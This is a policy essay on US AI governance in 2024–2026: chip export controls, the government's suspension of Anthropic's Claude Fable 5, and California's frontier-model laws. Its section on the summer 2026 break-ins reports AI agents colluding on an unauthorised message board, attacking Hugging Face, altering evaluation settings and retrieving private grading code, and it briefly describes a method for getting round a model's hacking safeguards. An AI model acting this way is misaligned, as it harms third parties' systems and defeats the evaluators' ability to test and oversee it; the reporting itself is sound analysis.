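China hawks see the chips as a military and economic asset. According to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), the United States limits China's access because it doesn't want the Chinese military to benefit. Supporters in the AI safety community mostly want the controls to buy time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that denying chips to autocracies gives democracies a buffer to build powerful AI more carefully. These supporters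 also want a way to control AI development, since officials would need to know where the chips are to enforce the international halt that MIRI wants.

China hawks want America to keep its lead, while safety advocates want it to give up some of that lead for the sake of caution. The two groups can support export controls without settling that disagreement, which made the alliance easy to form.

### What the think tanks did

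Critics say that the AI safety community's funders bought the policy. Some of the facts are undisputed. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Jason Matheny, its founding director, and Saif Khan, who wrote several of its early studies of AI chips and export controls, later worked in the Biden White House. Matheny took over RAND, a large policy research organisation, in 2022, and Open Philanthropy gave it more than $15 million the following year. Until the end of 2023 he also sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board.

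Critics infer from these links that a fear of extinction has been steering Washington's policy. An anonymous biosecurity researcher told Politico that funders linked to effective altruism had carried out "an epic infiltration". But when VentureBeat followed up the story in early 2024, the dispute was about how to stop criminals and foreign states from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, rather than about chip controls. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the US Defense Department, told the outlet that defence officials had worked on AI long before effective altruists arrived and were not being duped. Opinion within RAND was also divided. Marek Posard, a researcher there, called the movement's beliefs "not particularly helpful" for policy.

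The dates mostly support Beall. The first Trump administration cut the Chinese company Huawei off from American technology in 2019 and 2020, and pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's best machines out of China. Hawks wanted to deny China advanced chips before CSET published its main work on the subject. The think tanks probably had more influence on the design of the controls, because their former staff knew the supply chain in detail and held the relevant posts.

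The best evidence of the AI safety community's influence is location verification, a distinctive technical proposal that appeared in the community's papers a year before it appeared in a bill. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank with roots in effective altruism, published a design for it in 2024. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and using several servers can narrow down the area. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track where their advanced chips are.

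The method can confirm that a chip sold to Malaysia is still there, but it can't detect whether a Chinese company is renting the chip over the internet.

### Four years of controls and reversals

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips above set levels of processing power and data-transfer speed, along with tools for making advanced chips. It cited China's military modernisation and human rights abuses as reasons for the rule, and did not mention loss of control over AI. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market that transferred data just slowly enough to be legal. A year later the department restricted those too, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, which was weak at training models but good at running them.

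The AI diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department issued in the Biden administration's last week in January 2025, was much broader. It divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, China and other countries under arms embargoes could buy none, and most other countries faced national caps. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. It came closer than any other American measure to what the AI safety community wanted from compute policy, because it would have let one government keep track of large computing clusters almost everywhere. It also annoyed dozens of friendly governments. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, including the limits on model weights. In June 2026, however, the US government did use its export powers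 against an AI model.

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip, which stopped sales to China. It reversed course in July, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. That December Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's raw processing power, in exchange for what *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) describes as a 25% tariff. A government that believed these chips raised the risk of catastrophe would be unlikely to allow their sale in exchange for a share of the price.

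Congress tried to take some of these decisions away from the president. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill that included Republican senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling to China. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy huge numbers of chips, supported the act. They were the alliance's "bootleggers", Yandle's term for allies who profit from a moral cause. Nvidia lobbied against the act with the White House's backing, and negotiators dropped it from the final bill that December.

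The GAIN AI Act was a strange thing for anyone worried about losing control of AI to support, because any chip it kept from a Chinese laboratory would probably have gone to an American company trying to build a stronger model.

### The Nvidia scandal and the defence bill

Banks tried again with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which he got into the Senate's next defence bill in July 2026 (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). In what looked like a repeat of 2025, Nvidia and its competitor AMD were lobbying the White House in September to remove or soften the chip provisions (Mills, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026).

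In November, Jensen Huang confirmed a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. American authorities suspect her of spying for China, but Beijing denies this. Jensen Huang resigned, then returned 11 days later with Trump's support. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

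The scandal also exposed a split in the administration. Caputo and Curi's sources said that Trump had approved action against suspected smuggling three times, in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stalled each time. Lutnick warned that the controls would start a trade war. His department issued a new rule on 16 November. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that the department also restricted seven Asian firms, but that documents show the administration had approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies.

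Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported the next day, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three bills to the defence package. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after the H200.

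| Measure | What it would require | Where it is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | No sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, limits on remote access from China, and 30 days for Congress to block licences for other advanced chips | The guaranteed ban lasts only 18 months |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad | Inventory monitoring might replace real tracking |
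| MATCH Act | Limits on selling and servicing chipmaking tools from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, with 150 days for allies to align their rules | Negotiators replaced a ban on servicing with a need for US permission |

As of 4 December, none of this was law and Congress had not released the final package. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told the same programme that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending.

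The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced all three bills earlier in the year, before the scandal, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). The scandal made them much harder to oppose. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards and supports the bills, said it would now be "costly" for the White House to take Nvidia's side against Congress. His group and others had kept a proposal ready for a moment like this, but they had no part in causing the scandal.

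### Slowing AI and slowing China

The 2023 pause letter covered laboratories in every country, but by 2026 the politicians who wanted to restrict compute were mostly talking about China. This reframing narrowed the target and changed the reason for restrictions. The title of a Senate Banking Committee hearing on export controls, *Protecting America's AI Advantage*, describes the new aim well. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, complained that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits.

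A White House spokesman was even blunter, telling Newsweek that the most advanced chips must go to "U.S. SI innovators, not Chinese shell companies". If SI stands for superintelligence, as it seems to, the government wants to keep these chips from China so that Americans can build superintelligence, which MIRI wants nobody to build.

Opponents of domestic rules use the same race argument. In March 2025 OpenAI cited competition with China in proposals to the White House, both to support export controls and to ask for relief from state AI laws. That July the administration titled its AI action plan *Winning the Race*. If the worst outcome is that China develops advanced AI first, then a compulsory test or licence that delays an American company is itself a danger. Safety advocates who have told senators for years that a lead over China is vital can't easily argue that a few months' delay doesn't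 matter.

The AI safety community did not create this problem alone, since companies and hawks had talked about a race with China well before 2022 and would have used that argument against regulation anyway. Still, the alliance gave the race argument credibility as a safety concern. It's hard to see what the community got in return on domestic rules, because none of the three measures would require an American developer to test a model, report an incident or slow down.

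### Nvidia, David Sacks and their critics

Nvidia has attacked the alliance's motives as well as its policy. In 2025 the company dismissed the diffusion rule as the product of "doomer" science fiction, and Huang said on a podcast that being called a China hawk should be a badge of shame. In January 2026 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, endorsed a social media post claiming that former Obama and Biden staff and "Never Trumpers" were behind the AI OVERWATCH Act. The post singled out Amodei for hiring some of them. Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of scaring people to get regulations that suit it.

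Parts of this are true. Anthropic has hired officials who worked on AI and technology policy under Biden, and controls on Chinese competitors could benefit it commercially. But the bill's sponsors, Banks in the Senate and Brian Mast in the House, are Republican allies of Trump, which is hard to reconcile with the conspiracy. Elizabeth Warren, one of the Senate's most left-wing Democrats, campaigns with Banks for the same bill. Anthropic also gave up revenue in 2025 when it stopped serving Chinese-owned companies, though a company could do that for either principled or strategic reasons.

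According to Caputo and Curi, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded Trump and Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips helps national security because it discourages China from developing its own and keeps it dependent on the United States. If Huang is right, strict controls will eventually push China to make its own chips, and the United States will lose the leverage that makes the controls work. The Information Technology Industry Council, to which Nvidia belongs, also says the bills could undermine American competitiveness.

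Supporters of the controls reply that selling chips to China won't make it dependent on American suppliers, because Beijing has been funding a domestic chip industry since long before 2022 and discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 even after Washington allowed the sales. Nvidia now tells investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Faisal, although it still made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

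Nvidia was wrong about smuggling. In 2025 it ridiculed Anthropic for describing chips hidden in fake baby bumps and shipped with live lobsters, and until federal indictments that year it maintained that no smuggling was going on. On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believes smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China. Nvidia had already announced new compliance programmes that week (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Some overseas customers will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which helps establish where chips are. A version of the think tanks' location check is therefore coming into use before Congress has required one, though Huang warned that some customers and countries may refuse it.

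### Whether the controls make catastrophe less likely

The case for the controls depends first on whether they slow China down, and the evidence suggests they do. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, said that his company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money. In November 2026, Chinese companies were trying to rent Nvidia-powered computing capacity abroad because they feared tighter rules. Chip smuggling is also evidence, since people don't take legal risks to import what they can easily buy at home.

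Slowing China's AI development could reduce the risk from misuse, because fewer organisations would hold the most dangerous models. It might also make an agreement easier, because a treaty between the governments of two or three companies is simpler than one among the governments of twenty. Checks on where chips are located could help each side verify that the other is complying.

The most serious objection is that nobody has committed to using the lead for safety. Amodei's buffer reduces the risk of losing control only if the leading companies use it to slow down, and they also compete with one another. An American laboratory that pauses for six months may stay ahead of every Chinese competitor and still lose customers to an American rival, and export controls do not reduce that domestic competition.

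The controls may also make the international race worse. *The Manhattan Trap*, a 2025 paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, starts from the hawks' premise that superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power. If so, a country that sees itself losing has a strong reason to sabotage its rival, or even go to war, before the rival finishes. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has long worked on existential risk, doubts that China was racing towards superintelligence and warns that American talk of a race could help start one. Some evidence also suggests that scarcity makes Chinese laboratories more inventive. DeepSeek trained the model that alarmed Washington in January 2025 on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy the 2022 rule.

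The claim that controls rule out agreement with China is weaker. China signed the Bletchley Declaration a year after the October 2022 controls and weeks after the United States had tightened them. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both commitments were modest, and neither limited AI development. Chinese officials complained about American restrictions when the two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports a similar reaction to the current bills. The controls have strained relations but have not made agreement impossible, at least on subjects where neither side has to give up much.

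The controls have probably given America more time, but the AI safety community has won no say in how America uses it. Location verification looks like the community's most valuable gain, because the equipment used to catch smugglers could one day help enforce a limit that applies to everyone. The AI OVERWATCH Act is riskier. It would write a ban into law, which would stop a president from allowing sales of the best chips in exchange for a tariff, but for at least 18 months it would also stop a president from offering them to Beijing in return for a commitment on safety.

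## Washington after Claude Mythos: national-security officials take up AI risk

For almost four years, American officials had used export law to keep chips out of China. In June 2026, an administration that had come to office promising to leave AI companies alone used it against an American AI model, and nobody could use the model for more than two weeks.

### The position in 2025

Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety-test results to the government. It defined the models of concern as those that might evade human control through deception, carry out powerful cyber-attacks, or help people make weapons of mass destruction. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

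Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the announcement he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not loss of control.

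The AI Action Plan followed in July. In the foreword, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, three of Trump's senior advisers, called the AI race America's to win, and most of the plan is about building faster. But the full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), also gave CAISI the lead in testing frontier models for national-security risks, and backed research on how to control AI systems and what happens inside them. So the administration never completely dropped the catastrophic-risk argument, but it assigned misuse to security agencies and left loss of control to researchers.

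CAISI continued to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release, under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

### Claude Mythos and the order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

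Mythos moved officials in a way that arguments about superintelligence had not, probably because a security agency can test a model's ability to hack and already knows the likely culprits, such as Chinese and Russian intelligence services. Haas's theory starts with a shock, which in this case came from a company's product. The resulting policy gave the leading role to an intelligence agency.

Officials also saw Mythos as an American asset. PPC Land (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Washington opposed sharing Mythos broadly with other governments because it wanted to stay ahead, and that the EU had to ask the US for permission to access the model.

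The administration took longer to agree on a policy. It reportedly debated for months how to weigh worries about AI-assisted attacks against the wish not to hold the industry back, according to the law firm A&O Shearman in *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026). In May, Trump pulled one version of an executive order after technology executives had gathered at the White House for the signing, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026).

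He signed another version on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave three departments 60 days to design a classified test of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before offering it to other trusted partners, which officials help to choose. Every step is voluntary, and under one clause the order cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence.

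The order is narrower than what CAISI was already doing. It has no test for biological or chemical weapons, and nothing on whether a model deceives its operators or resists correction. It doesn't name CAISI, although the centre's parent agency is among the bodies the three departments must consult.

*White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House denied in a social media post that it was conducting oversight of AI models. PPC Land, by contrast, ran a headline saying that Trump had revived the safety review he abolished 17 months earlier. The headline is about half right, because review before release did come back, but Biden's compulsory reporting and his concern with models that evade control did not. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" and drew attention to the system behind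 it. A company that wants government contracts, or just goodwill, may not feel free to refuse.

### The export order on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its newest Mythos model with safeguards against hacking. The government helped test it beforehand and approved the release, according to a person close to the company cited by the cybersecurity site teiss.

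Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give Fable 5 or the more capable Mythos 5 to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees in the United States. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any compulsory licence for AI models. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. It had no way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

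A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards, prompted the directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the method as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and said other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic was not neutral, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter that called the threat overstated. The report did have some substance, because in one case the researchers got Fable to write code that demonstrated an attack, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

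Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. According to an expert cited by teiss, the Commerce Department had never used this power. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The order also covered Canadians, which makes that regulation an odd basis for it.

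The harder legal question is whether anyone had exported anything. If an engineer in Ohio hands controlled blueprints to a Chinese colleague, American law can treat that as an export to China, but the colleague has to receive the technology itself. As the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, a Fable user types a prompt and gets a reply, and never sees the model's weights or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

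The department's best argument would be that access to a model leaks the technology through distillation, in which a competitor asks the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay replies that export rules on releases to foreigners do not cover compiled software, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from it.

The letter was not public until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Two days later, members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to question this new use of export powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued.

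Anthropic and the government negotiated an end to the order before any court struck it down. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. In return Anthropic promised to look for security problems, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back. He wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. In AI research, a model is aligned if it does what its developers intend. Lutnick reframed the term to mean alignment with the country's interests.

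The order probably affected other companies too. According to Mayer Brown, another developer announced on 26 June that it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The request was voluntary, but it was probably harder to refuse because the government had just taken a competitor's product off the market.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI would score the test. On 19 July, according to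 an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed the settings of the evaluation and retrieved private grading code.

Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed break-ins by their own models.

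These incidents gave the loss-of-control argument its first public examples with real victims. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and no foreign state was behind them. The examples support only part of the argument, however. The agents acted against human intentions, but they were taking a hacking test, so breaking into things was already their task. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, and the companies could still shut the agents down.

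On 3 August, days after the disclosures, a White House official announced that the voluntary tests were ready (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The June order's 60-day deadline had fallen on 1 August, so the tests arrived roughly on schedule and may not have been a response to the break-ins. They still measured hacking ability, which shows what a model can do when someone asks. The problem in July was what agents did without being asked, and a capable agent that stays within its limits could get the same score as one that doesn't. Outsiders couldn't check whether the government looked at anything else, because the White House had not released the framework, the metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

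The June order's criminal section also fits the problem poorly. It directs prosecutors to pursue anyone who uses AI to break into computers, but American hacking law mainly punishes people who break in on purpose, and the companies had not meant their agents to get out.

A clearer change came on 29 September, when Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, an outside auditor should check them again, and a committee of independent directors should oversee everyone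 else. Trump has therefore signed a document that covers part of the loss-of-control argument and uses "alignment" in the researchers' sense rather than Lutnick's.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei signed but called it only "a start", whereas David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Self-policing depends on internal warnings, but on the day of the signing, as Basu also notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the break-ins.

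Trump signed an order the same day that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. The term now officially covers any chatbot, so a proposal like ControlAI's to ban superintelligence sounds like a proposal to ban AI. Even Trump seems to have been somewhat uneasy about the word. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as saying on 4 December that "sometimes it might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that."

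### Fast power, few rules

| Measure | Dangers it covers | Who judges | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Weapons, cyber-attacks, evasion of human control | Companies test and report to the government | Compulsory reporting, until Trump revoked it |
| Trump's order, 2 June 2026 | Hacking ability | NSA, using a classified test | None for developers |
| Letter to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | Foreign nationals' access to two models | Commerce Secretary | Binding on one company for 18 days |
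| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, alignment, unintended hacking | Companies and their auditors | None |

Longtime advocates of AI regulation could take some satisfaction from this record. Congress never enacted the licensing that Anderljung and colleagues discussed in 2023, but security officials had a scheme for pre-release testing within two months of Mythos. Ten days later, they cut off worldwide access to a frontier model in one evening. Britain's institute has no such power. The episode also makes it hard to argue that governments are too slow, or too dependent on AI companies, to stop a model already on sale.

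Discretion has advantages in an emergency. If a model were helping criminals shut down hospitals, few people would want to wait for judges to decide what counts as an export. There is also a case for secrecy, because developers could train their models for a hacking test if it were published.

But the Fable order is a poor example of what advocates wanted. According to the source close to Anthropic, the government recalled a model it had just approved. Other models shared the weakness, and Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. Without a published threshold, developers can't tell which finding would trigger the next letter. Researchers may also hesitate to report a flaw if the likely result is a worldwide recall.

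When officials use a power that has no written standard, people are also more likely to suspect their motives. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", meaning that Trump's movement already disliked him. No public evidence proves that this influenced Lutnick, who lifted the order fairly quickly, but a written test would have made it easier to tell. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent process that Congress writes into law.

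Regulating by nationality was also strange. The order allowed Anthropic to serve an American criminal, although in practice the company could not tell Americans apart from other users. A system that escapes its operators' control is just as dangerous when the operators are American.

On the evidence so far, the critics have the better case. Officials can now act as quickly as safety advocates had hoped, but they have no public rules for when to do so, and no official test for loss of control has appeared.

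### Who would test for loss of control

Security officials could address loss of control within their existing way of thinking. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, compares AI to nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. It would have government laboratories and security agencies publish a scale of hazard levels within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and loss of control, and higher levels would require stronger safeguards. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, much as federal examiners do at large banks. The proposal justifies all these measures, including those for loss of control, on national-security grounds.

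Jake Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, also wants the tests to be public and standardised. Taylor established CAISI and now runs an AI company. His proposal is nearly the opposite of a classified NSA benchmark, though the government could keep its hacking test secret and publish others. A test for loss of control would be harder to write than either, because models increasingly infer that they may be in a test.

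CAISI would be the obvious body to attempt it, but the centre is struggling. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the successor resigned after a few months. Trump ordered it renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

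The same report cites two former officials who said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear the White House will soften findings that the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and money. Bills in Congress would give the centre a basis in law. Trump has also commissioned a report on AI's risks from his council of science advisers. His administration has not explained how it will check whether the six companies keep the promises they made in September.

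## California, New York and Illinois: company safety frameworks become state law

The White House Accord of September 2026 relies on AI companies to police themselves. Three states had already passed laws on the subject. California requires the largest developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them. New York will require the same from 2027 and Illinois from 2028. The catastrophic-risk argument is probably more evident in these laws than in any other American statute, but they are much weaker than the bill the argument's supporters first proposed.

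### Companies write their own rules

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable models. The agency would test for dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself onto other computers, and could revoke the licence of a company that broke the rules. Two years later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

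In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test models before release, protect model weights from theft and report on their models' limitations. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues checked the public conduct of 16 companies against these commitments and gave them an average score of 53% overall and 17% for protecting weights. The scores reflect only what companies disclosed, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security, so the 17% may understate how well they protect weights.

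Company safety frameworks were the AI safety community's idea. In 2023 the evaluation team (later METR) at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center promoted them under the name "responsible scaling policy". Anthropic published the first that September, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to write one.

A framework sets out in advance which precautions a company will take against specific dangers. For example, if tests show that a model could help someone with ordinary scientific training make a biological weapon, the company commits to secure the weights better, filter the model's answers more strictly, and hold the model back until both measures are in place. Most frameworks cover misuse, and several also cover loss of control. But the company chooses the thresholds, runs the tests, decides whether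 the model has passed, and can rewrite the framework. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

### SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill that would have made some of these precautions compulsory. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. The argument for the bill was fairly explicit about extinction. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that June, *SB 1047* (2024), opens with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned that losing control of AI could end in human extinction.

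The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in the version that reached the governor, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same number used in Biden's executive order, at a cost of over $100 million. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The definition covered loss of control as well as misuse, because it included harm on that scale by a model acting with limited human oversight, if a person who did the same thing would be guilty of a serious crime.

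Before training a model, a developer had to protect it from theft, write a safety protocol with a testing procedure, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy under its control. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent this. It could not use or release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The developer had to report any safety incident to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and from 2026 an outside auditor would check its compliance every year. Data-centre operators had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model, and be able to shut down their use of it.

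The attorney general could sue a developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximums were $20 million and $60 million, on top of any damages. Companies could not use contracts to pass the liability on to their customers.

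An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general seek penalties for unsafe practices before anything went wrong, and created a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee developers. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to Wiener offering support if he changed both provisions. The company argued that nobody yet knew the best precautions, so the state should let developers experiment and hold them responsible for the results. Wiener accepted much of this in August. He limited penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger, although the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a violation earlier, and he replaced the proposed agency with a nine-member board. He also changed the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety to a duty to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. Dario Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's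 benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies backed the bill, as did Elon Musk, who owned one of those companies, xAI. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi criticised it as a threat to innovation, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes strong resistance from Silicon Valley, including from OpenAI. The company argued that the federal government should set rules on national security and that the bill might drive talent out of California. Wiener answered that the bill covered anyone doing business in the state, so companies couldn't avoid it by moving to Texas.

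Meta and supporters of open models objected more specifically to the bill's duty of care. Anyone can download and modify an open model. The bill's shutdown duty applied only to copies that the original developer controlled, but its duty to take reasonable care also covered many copies that others had modified. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li argued that developers would respond by keeping their models closed, which would hurt universities and small companies. That was a real drawback of the bill, although someone worried about bioweapons might answer that a model nobody can withdraw after release needs more care beforehand.

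The legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

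Taken literally, this is an argument for a broader law. But exactly one year later Newsom signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations and a revenue test that exempted more companies from its main duties. The threshold therefore seems unlikely to have been his main objection to the first law, which, unlike the second, included a duty to prevent harm.

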